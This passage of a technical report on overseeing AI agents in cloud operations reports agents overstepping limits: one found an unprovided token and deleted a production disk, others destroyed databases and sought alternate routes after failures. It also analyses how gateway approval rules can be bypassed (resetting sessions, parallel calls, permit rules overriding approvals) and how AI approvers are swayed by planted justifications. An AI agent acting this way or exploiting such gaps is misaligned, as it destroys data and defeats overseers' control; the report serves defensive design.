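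The case for blaming access control is that the platform will enforce the permissions a company sets, whereas an agent may break a written instruction. Two people who lost data to agents largely accept this. Crane wants restrictions enforced in tokens and APIs because he regards instructions to a model as advisory, and he considers Railway's failings arguably worse than Cursor's. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility himself and argues for access boundaries over trying to block every dangerous command.

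When critics said PocketOS had given its agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Crane hadn't meant to give the agent that access, but anything that runs on a developer's machine can use a token it finds there, so companies have to count such tokens as part of an agent's permissions.

The case for blaming the AI is that the agents chose drastic actions that the job did not call for. Few engineers would respond to mismatched credentials in a test system by searching for a token and deleting a disk. Railway had reason to blame the customer's token, but it also acknowledges the agents' part in this. Abdelwahab writes that agents move faster than people and often lack a sense of how much damage a command can do. A role with broad permissions may cause no trouble for years when a cautious engineer uses it, then lead to an outage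 in an agent's first week.

Amazon's point about manual actions also leaves out how often agents act. Suppose an engineer and an agent each make a destructive mistake once in 100,000 actions, but the agent takes 50 times as many actions. With the same permissions, the agent will cause 50 times as many accidents. A real comparison would need figures for both engineers and agents. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check.

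In March 2026, after several outages of its retail website, Amazon listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors in an internal briefing note and acknowledged that safeguards were not yet fully established, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the engineering meeting, and that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

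Amazon replied that only one of those outages involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. That denial is consistent with the peer review it announced in February, which applied to production access at AWS regardless of the tool used. A rule that applied only to agents would not have covered the retail incident, because a person made the change.

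Nobody has a reliable count of such accidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security products, and a list of accidents cannot show how often agents do the same work safely. Reports have continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), described a case in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an agent with access to a production server had wiped months of editing. Both cases are much less well documented than the three above.

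*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) traces some of the failures of November 2026 to hurried patches for security flaws that AI had found. These should not be counted as outages caused by AI agents, and requiring approval for an agent's actions would not have prevented them.

On the evidence so far, access control is a more dependable remedy than improving the agent's judgement, even where that judgement was the more surprising failure. Restricting access need not make an agent much less useful. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes how a team at Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms in its production systems. In one case the agent diagnosed a problem in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night, and the engineer on call decided what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, so the team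 could require approval for all the others without interrupting most of the agent's work.

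## Approval rules enforced on an agent's tool calls

A company can enforce its own approval rules at a gateway between an agent and the cloud's interfaces. The gateway inspects each call and can let read-only calls through while requiring approval for the rest. Its rules can also cover operations that the AWS and Azure approval services leave out, such as deleting a live database.

### What enters the gateway and what comes out

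AWS's product is AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools, other agents and language models. Agents usually call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. The gateway's rule-checking feature, Policy, left preview on 3 March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026).

Suppose the hospital's agent tries to shorten backup retention. It calls the tool `set_backup_retention` through the gateway, with the backup plan and the new number of days as arguments. The gateway checks the tool name, the arguments and the calling principal against the hospital's rules, then allows or denies the call. It passes only allowed calls to the tool, which makes the change in the cloud.

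As in IAM, the gateway denies calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Unlike AWS Multi-party approval, the gateway cannot hold a call and email the approvers, so the hospital has to supply another tool for the agent to request a person's approval. When the agent later attempts the operation, the gateway must be able to check that the person approved it.

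AWS first had customers write these rules in the Cedar language. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains. This makes Cedar rules easy to audit, but they cannot take into account an approval obtained by an earlier call.

### Rules that look back at earlier calls

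By August 2026, AWS had released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about past events. A Dogwood rule can check whether something happened within a certain time, how often it happened, how many different values occurred, or what the amounts total. AWS says the published interpreter is only for exploring and testing the language. To use it for real decisions, a company would need to build an event log with authenticated entries and reliable timestamps.

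AgentCore supplies that log for what it calls temporal policies. Each request carries a session ID, and the gateway looks up the agent's earlier actions in that session before allowing or denying the call. When a permitted call completes, the gateway records the arguments and the result. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the gateway records a denied call as an error, so a blocked request cannot satisfy a rule that checks for a completed approval.

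### A refund above $500

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through the example of a bank's customer service agent. The bank's rule is that a refund of more than $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge, recorded in the previous 30 minutes. In Dogwood, the rule has five parts, the last two of which go inside the braces of the third:

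| Part of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource )` | Bans refunds, whoever the caller is |
| `when { context.input.amount > 500 }` | Limits the ban to refunds above 500 |
| `unless temporal { formerly within 30m AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{ … } }` | Lifts the ban if a matching call to the approval tool completed in the last 30 minutes |
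| `input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id` | Requires the approved charge to be the one the agent is now refunding |
| `output.approved: true` | Requires the supervisor's answer to have been yes |

The gateway would treat these refunds as follows:

| The agent tries to refund | Approval on record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $400 on charge A | None | This rule does not block it |
| $800 on charge A | None | Denied |
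| $800 on charge A | Charge A, 10 minutes ago | This rule does not block it |
| $800 on charge A | Charge A, 45 minutes ago | Denied |
| $800 on charge A | Charge B, 10 minutes ago | Denied |

The bank also needs a separate rule that permits refunds, because this one only takes permission away.

The rule is more precise than a temporary role on Azure or Google Cloud, but it has gaps. It matches the charge but not the amount, so an agent with approval for an $800 refund could issue one for $5,000 unless the refund tool blocked it. The agent could also refund the same charge several times within the 30 minutes. Two refunds of $500 need no approval, because neither is above the limit. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same problem with an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold. A second rule that caps the total would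 help. If the refund tool counts in cents, the rule would require approval for anything above $5.

The rule also doesn't check who approved. To separate duties, whoever builds `request_approval` has to make sure the answer comes from a supervisor and not from the person who gave the agent the job. Dogwood can count distinct values, so it could probably require two different approvers if the tool returned their names, but AWS's AgentCore documentation lists only counts and sums.

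The hospital could adapt the rule to its retention cut, for which AWS has no approval gate:

```
forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"set_backup_retention", resource )
when { context.input.days < 90 }
unless temporal {
    formerly within 30m AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
        input.plan_id: context.input.plan_id,
        input.days: context.input.days,
        output.approved: true
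    }
};
```

This version also matches the number of days, so the agent could not use an approval for 30-day retention to cut retention to seven days. The approval tool would have to accept both values and show them to the approver.

### Using up an approval

AWS also publishes a rule meant to make each approval valid for only one action. In *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a bank's investment agent needs an adviser's approval for any trade of $25,000 or more. The rule permits such a trade only if no other trade has completed since the last approval.

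This stops an agent from treating one approval as permission for a whole series of trades. But the rule doesn't tie the approval to a particular trade, so the agent could get approval to sell one share and then sell a different one instead. A small trade that needed no approval would also use up the approval for a large one.

Parallel calls may cause a more serious problem. InfoQ reports AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 limit that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third. The one-approval rule checks for completed trades, so an agent that sent two large trades together could probably make both with one approval. AgentCore authorizes only one request at a time in each session, but it could authorize the second trade before the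 first is complete.

### Sessions and their limits

The gateway's caller supplies the session ID, and a new session starts with an empty history. Starting a new session can't bypass an approval rule, because the gateway finds no approval and denies the call, but it can bypass a spending cap, because the total goes back to zero. The hospital should therefore have its own software create the session ID, out of the agent's control.

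AWS gives two conflicting accounts of what happens when the ID is missing. Its documentation states that the request fails if the gateway has any temporal policy. Its article on the investment agent states that the gateway creates a new ID, which would let an agent escape a cap by leaving the ID out. Customers who rely on caps should test how their gateway handles a missing ID.

AWS's documentation gave these other limits in August 2026:

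| Limit | Consequence for the hospital |
|---|---|
| Rules can look back at most 24 hours | An approval from Monday morning cannot support an action on Tuesday afternoon |
| Adding or changing a temporal policy ends active sessions | Agents lose the approvals they have and must ask again |
| The gateway and its targets must share an account and region | The recovery account needs its own gateway |
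| Up to 25 temporal policies per policy engine, with three temporal operators each | Complicated procedures may not fit |

If the approval tool returns immediately but a person decides hours later, the record of the completed call will not contain the approval. The agent then needs another tool to fetch the decision, and the rule must check for that tool's result.

### Greenlight

AWS announced a preview of Greenlight on 1 December 2026. It helps customers write such rules and check them before use. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

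1. Greenlight denies the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the customer chooses which to open.
2. The customer selects material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
3. Greenlight checks the draft by automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. It flags rules that conflict and routes to resources that the agent should not reach.
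4. The customer sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight installs the approved rules in AgentCore Gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that confines an agent. The agent cannot change them there.

Customers can later supply records of the agent's activity, from which Greenlight proposes changes for them to approve.

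The analyst Frank Dickson, in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), points out that AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent before Greenlight, and that Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for doing so in April. He credits Greenlight with checking every possible order of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, a hospital agent that can read patient records and send email can leak the records.

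This appears to fill a gap that AWS acknowledged when it released Dogwood, which was that Cedar's automated reasoning tools could not analyse conditions about past events. But Greenlight mainly allows or blocks calls. Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech asks whether it allows, blocks or refers to a person an action that no rule covers. The default denial blocks the use of tools and destinations that the customer has not opened. It is less clear what happens when an agent uses a permitted tool in a way that nobody foresaw.

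### What a proof leaves open

Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic proves an agent cannot break a specified rule. Such a proof covers every case that the mathematical model represents, which testing cannot do. It also rests on assumptions, which Dickson says AWS discloses openly in its documentation. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately. It covers only the gateway that the customer names and does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover a different spelling.

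In the refund example, suppose a programmer made `request_approval` return `approved: true` whenever a supervisor didn't answer. The gateway would enforce the rule correctly and still allow those refunds.

A mathematical proof can show that a rulebook is consistent but, as Dickson points out, not that its rules are the right ones for the company. For example, several of AWS's rules for the investment agent do not do what AWS intends.

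One rule is supposed to stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser. As published, it does the reverse and permits trades unless the adviser has been in contact within 15 minutes. Another is supposed to cap the total value of trades at $60,000, but it adds up amounts from requests for market prices.

A larger problem is that, when the rules are combined, one can let a call bypass another's approval requirement. AWS wrote all seven as permits, and according to its documentation, a call is allowed if at least one permit applies and nothing forbids it. A customer who installed all seven would allow a $30,000 trade without approval as long as the agent had fetched the market price in the last 30 seconds. The refund rule avoids this because it is a `forbid`, which no permit can override. Approval requirements should also be written as `forbid` rules.

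Automated reasoning could expose these mistakes if somebody also stated the result they wanted, such as "no large trade without approval", and asked whether the rules guaranteed it. Without such a statement, a backwards rule still counts as valid. AWS warns that the checks on rules translated from ordinary language do not confirm that a rule matches its author's intent.

Some instructions are ambiguous in ordinary language. A limit on money "transferred" could count all attempts or only completed transfers, so the rule has to specify which. Other instructions can't be translated into rules. Dogwood cannot identify weekends or public holidays, so the hospital could not write a rule that requires a second approver on Sundays. Before enforcing any rule, the hospital should list a dozen calls and the result it expects from each, including several that must fail, and try them in AgentCore's log-only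 mode, which records decisions without enforcing them.

### The case against reviewing every step

AWS presents Greenlight as an alternative to having people check everything an agent does. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel such checking defeats the purpose of automation, because agents are constantly waiting for someone. Garman argued that agents need some check, saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps gives "about a 35% success rate".

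The exact figure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The calculation uses an illustrative error rate of 0.1% and assumes that errors are independent, that nobody corrects them and that a single error ruins the job.

Changing the assumptions changes the result a good deal. If errors cluster, more jobs succeed. With the same average of one error per 1,000 steps, but all of the errors in one job out of ten, 90% of jobs would have none. Corrections matter too. If some check catches a share *c* of the errors in time for the agent to recover, the chance of success is (1 − 0.001 × (1 − *c*))^1000:

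| Share of errors caught and corrected | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

The formula is the same whether a person or a gateway catches the errors, but a gateway catches only errors that break a rule. If the hospital's agent restores the wrong patient's file using a tool and arguments that the rules allow, the gateway allows the call. Blocking a call prevents harm but doesn't complete the job, so it raises the success rate only if the agent then finds the right way to continue.

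Garman makes a stronger case about the time human review takes. At 30 seconds a step, checking 1,000 steps would take more than eight hours, and people who approve that many requests tend to stop reading them. But few companies need to review every step. In the Kiro team's incident agent, 3.1% of tool calls did more than read information. At that rate, a person would review 31 calls in a job of 1,000, which would take about 15 minutes. AWS's arithmetic therefore supports automatic rules for most calls but doesn't count against human approval for a few, and AWS's own refund rule still involves a supervisor.

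### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft reached a similar position after running an agent in production for a year. Azure SRE Agent (SRE is short for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping systems running) is a language model with tools, an environment for running code, and access to production resources. The team gives it narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and requires human approval for actions that change anything.

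Mehta and Agarwal (2026) explain in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* why Microsoft found this insufficient. People who must approve every meaningful action are still operating the system "one click at a time", only through a different interface. Standing credentials avoid the wait for approval, but an agent that holds them could do great damage. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the runtime, the software environment in which the agent works, so that more actions would be safe without a person's approval. It kept human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

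Microsoft designs on the assumption that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing. An attacker might plant an instruction in a log file that the agent reads while investigating a fault, or the agent might go wrong on its own. A prompt can't guarantee that the agent will behave correctly, and neither can a control the agent can inspect or influence, because the agent may switch that control off with its next call.

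The PocketOS and DataTalks.Club accidents support this last point, since both agents looked for another way when their first attempt failed. A runtime that never exposed the production credentials would have helped in both cases, whatever the agents decided to do. It would not have helped with actions that the job required and the runtime therefore allowed, and Microsoft still wants a person involved in those.

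### Which callers the rules bind

A gateway's weakness is that it checks only the calls that pass through it. AWS describes enforcement as covering all tool traffic routed through the gateway, which leaves out every other caller in the company.

| | Rule at a gateway or runtime | Approval service on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it | Agents whose calls pass through it | Every caller without standing access that avoids the gate |
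| What it can cover | Any operation that the company offers as a tool | A short list on AWS and Azure; most roles on Google Cloud |
| What it can match | Exact arguments and earlier calls | One operation on AWS; a temporary role on Azure and Google Cloud |
| Who collects approvals | A tool that the company builds | The provider |

The gateway does not check requests that engineers make by hand, or those from an agent that finds another way to the cloud. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion directly to the hosting provider, so the request would not have passed through a gateway in front of its official tools. A sandbox that blocked unapproved network destinations might have stopped the deletion, provided the agent's job did not require access to that provider.

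Agents that run commands on a developer's machine are also hard to govern with rules that match arguments. A "run a command" tool takes only a line of text as its argument, and a rule that forbids `terraform destroy` would miss a script that contains it. The company gets much better control from narrow tools, such as one that can only change retention.

The hospital can block the most obvious way to bypass its gateway by giving the retention tool permission to change backup plans and removing that permission from the agent's own role. Ordinary IAM then refuses the agent's direct calls to AWS to change those plans. The hospital should also restrict who can edit the gateway's rules. None of the seven operations that AWS Multi-party approval protects involves AgentCore, so one administrator with the right permissions could switch the approval rule to log-only mode without anyone else's approval.

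Even then, the rule does not apply to the hospital's human backup administrator, who can still shorten retention without approval. To apply the rule to her, the hospital would have to remove her permission too and make her use the same tool. It would also need an emergency account that could reach AWS if the gateway failed, and that account would bypass the approval rule.

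## How reliably human and AI approvers judge requests

An approval gate stops a bad request only if the approver recognizes it as bad. AWS's one-time codes, for example, help confirm the voter's identity but not that the vote is right. The best measurements of approvers' judgement come from coding agents, which may ask their users for permission dozens of times a day.

### How people treat permission prompts

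Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem to read plans more critically than single commands.

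Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who see many requests to approve them without checking. Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had chosen automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

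### How often people catch a bad request

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own systems and had little to lose, so engineers protecting a real database would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to support its automated alternative to prompts. Even so, human reviewers would need to catch far more of these commands to be dependable.

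People did better in a shorter and simpler test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet after reading a plain description of the action. Some may have welcomed the call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. The deletion is closer to the actions that cloud services require approval for.

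Careful people also miss errors that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers received code from an agent, some of it with a defect that the visible checks did not catch. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a request is safe.

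A visible defect made participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a hospital can't count on last year's incident to keep its approvers alert.

### Whether this applies to formal approvals

Approval fatigue should be weaker for a security lead who receives four requests a year than for a programmer who receives fifty in an afternoon. The programmer wants the job finished, and each prompt interrupts it. The security lead has no stake in the job and usually has up to 24 hours to respond, so the 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for her.

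But she also knows less about the job than the programmer does, and bad requests are much rarer than in most of these experiments. If every request for three years has been legitimate, she has little reason to expect the next one to be fraudulent.

The closest evidence comes from code review, where a second person accepts or rejects a change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier periods to 36.8% in their later ones. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

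The agents' code may have improved enough to justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but the fall in comments suggests that reviewers were looking less closely. Half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so scrutiny may decline after far fewer requests than a coding agent generates in a day. None of these studies observed approvers using the AWS, Azure or Google Cloud services.

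### What an approver needs to see

Better information helps approvers judge requests, but it takes longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's rules. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so an approver can spot the violation only by learning how the agent made the file.

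Each participant used one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

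Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain, because only 20 people used each display and the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

A clearer display can also create false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people test a new way of showing a web agent's work. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

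For the hospital's retention cut, an approver would need to know the following:

| Information | In this request | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact operation | Change a backup policy | The platform |
| Target | The production patient-record vault | The platform |
| Parameters | From 90 days to 30 | The platform |
| Earlier steps | What the agent has already read or changed | A log that the agent cannot edit |
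| Reversibility | Whether anyone can recover the deleted backups | Someone who knows the system |
| Reason | To save storage costs | Amira, who asked for it |

An approver who sees the exact command may not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 31 of its 290 cases, prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

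The stated reason is the hardest item to trust, because the agent may have written it. On Azure and Google Cloud, where the approver approves a role, the agent's explanation may also be the only source for the operation, target and parameters. If the agent has misunderstood its job, all of this information can be wrong.

An agent can mislead an approver without lying. The PocketOS agent, which apparently mistook a production volume for a test one, might have described its request as "Delete unused staging volume", and a busy approver might have agreed. Hossain and colleagues' design avoids this by taking the facts from a separate record of the agent's calls and never from the agent's own account. Without such a record, the hospital's approver should look up the target herself and phone Amira before giving the justification much weight.

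### The case for AI approvers

An AI approver can respond at any hour and compare every request with its ticket. In Anthropic's experiment, an AI classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose between the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

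In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. An AI approver is therefore likely to judge a high volume of routine requests better than a person who has stopped reading them.

### Where AI approvers fail

The same classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorized it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is worrying in an approver, whose main job is to decide whether someone authorized an action.

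Requesters can also try to influence an AI approver through the text it reads. A thief could write a justification designed to persuade the model, or plant instructions in the ticket. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its tools from the classifier's input, to keep the agent from persuading it to approve an action. As a result, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from, such as the number of the job that the agent wants to cancel. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had devised, down from 12%.

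Responsibility for an AI approver's mistake is also unclear. A security lead who approves a deletion can explain why she did. If an agent approves it, the responsible person might be the developer who wrote its instructions or the administrator who made it an approver. The hospital can name an owner for the agent, but that person will not have considered the request. NIST's dual-authorization control requires two authorized "individuals", so an auditor may not accept an agent as one of them.

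Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those are the changes for which companies most need cloud approval gates.

### When two approvers make the same mistake

A second approver helps only with the bad requests that the first one misses. Suppose each approver misses 10% of bad requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if the second misses 60% of the bad requests that the first misses, both miss 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%. Out of 1,000 bad requests, 60 would then get through instead of 10.

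| Share of the first approver's misses that the second also misses | Bad requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% |
| 45% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 6% |
| 100% (identical) | 10% |

The 45% row uses a measurement from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on questions about language. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two models that each have a 10% miss rate would both miss about 4.5% of the time (0.10² + 0.39 × 0.10 × 0.90). The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

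Choosing models from different companies does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. (This is not the 60% in the calculation above, because two approvers who both wrongly approve a request always give the same answer.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove their shared errors.

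The voting rule also affects reliability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority outvotes the one model that notices a problem. On Google Cloud, a single denial ends the request, so a panel of AI approvers would probably catch more problems there than under majority voting.

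All these figures come from test questions, so they can't give exact estimates for cloud approvals, but they make 1% look too optimistic for two AI approvers. Two people can also share errors, for example if both believe the same false justification.

### Teams of agents and diffusion of responsibility

Agents can also fail because each leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which mattered more. Each team had a manager and eight coders,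 who each worked on one part of the program.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent or from the team's performance on another task.

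Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program. When they found harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each coder had a separate reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or a manager reviewed everything. This was true even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized to change any part of it.

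The agents in this study were building software, not voting on cloud requests, and models from other companies may behave differently. But a similar failure could happen at the hospital. One approving agent might check that a ticket exists and another that the backup's name is correct, while neither considers whether anyone should delete it. The hospital should make one approver responsible for that whole question, with the power to deny the request.

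### Remedies and their costs

The hospital can reduce approval fatigue by using gateway rules to send approvers fewer, more serious requests, but then nobody reviews the operations that the rules permit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan instead of each step as another way to reduce fatigue. Approvers seem to pay closer attention to plans, but they can still miss a dangerous detail, as Grigorev did when he approved `terraform destroy`.

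Asking approvers less often doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Yan let one group write standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. That group approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, because the first group's rules determined what they were asked, but the result is evidence against relying on fewer prompts alone.

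*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate the same action as less harmful when it appears to be their own. Using a different model as the approver avoids this bias, but a second model costs more to run and maintain, may be less capable than the first, and still shares many of its errors. Giving the approver different evidence, such as the platform's log instead of the agent's summary, may help more than changing the model.

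Requiring at least one human vote gives the hospital someone who can phone Amira and answer for the decision. But the hospital has to wait for that vote, especially at night, and the vote is worth little if the person doesn't look at the request. In Anthropic's figures, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have cut the share that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

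People can also approve actions despite an AI's warning. In another of Yan's groups, a model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. This result favours the two-level arrangement on Google Cloud, in which an AI approver can deny a request before it reaches a person.

Having the AI approve first creates a different problem, because the person then knows its decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. It suggests having people record their own view first, which takes extra time.

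AWS's test approvals are harmless, but the hospital can find out whether approvers are really checking by sending them seeded test requests, which are deliberately wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this method, with the system blocking the test action before it takes effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvers take and how often they reject requests. On Google Cloud, the hospital could send a suspicious request for a role on an empty project, where a wrong approval would do no harm.

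Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff performance. Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests without getting better at spotting real fraud.

A few tests provide little evidence about any one person. An approver who misses half of all bad requests has a 6% chance of passing four tests in a row (0.5⁴), while one who misses only 10% has a 34% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). More tests would distinguish the two better but give approvers more requests to read.
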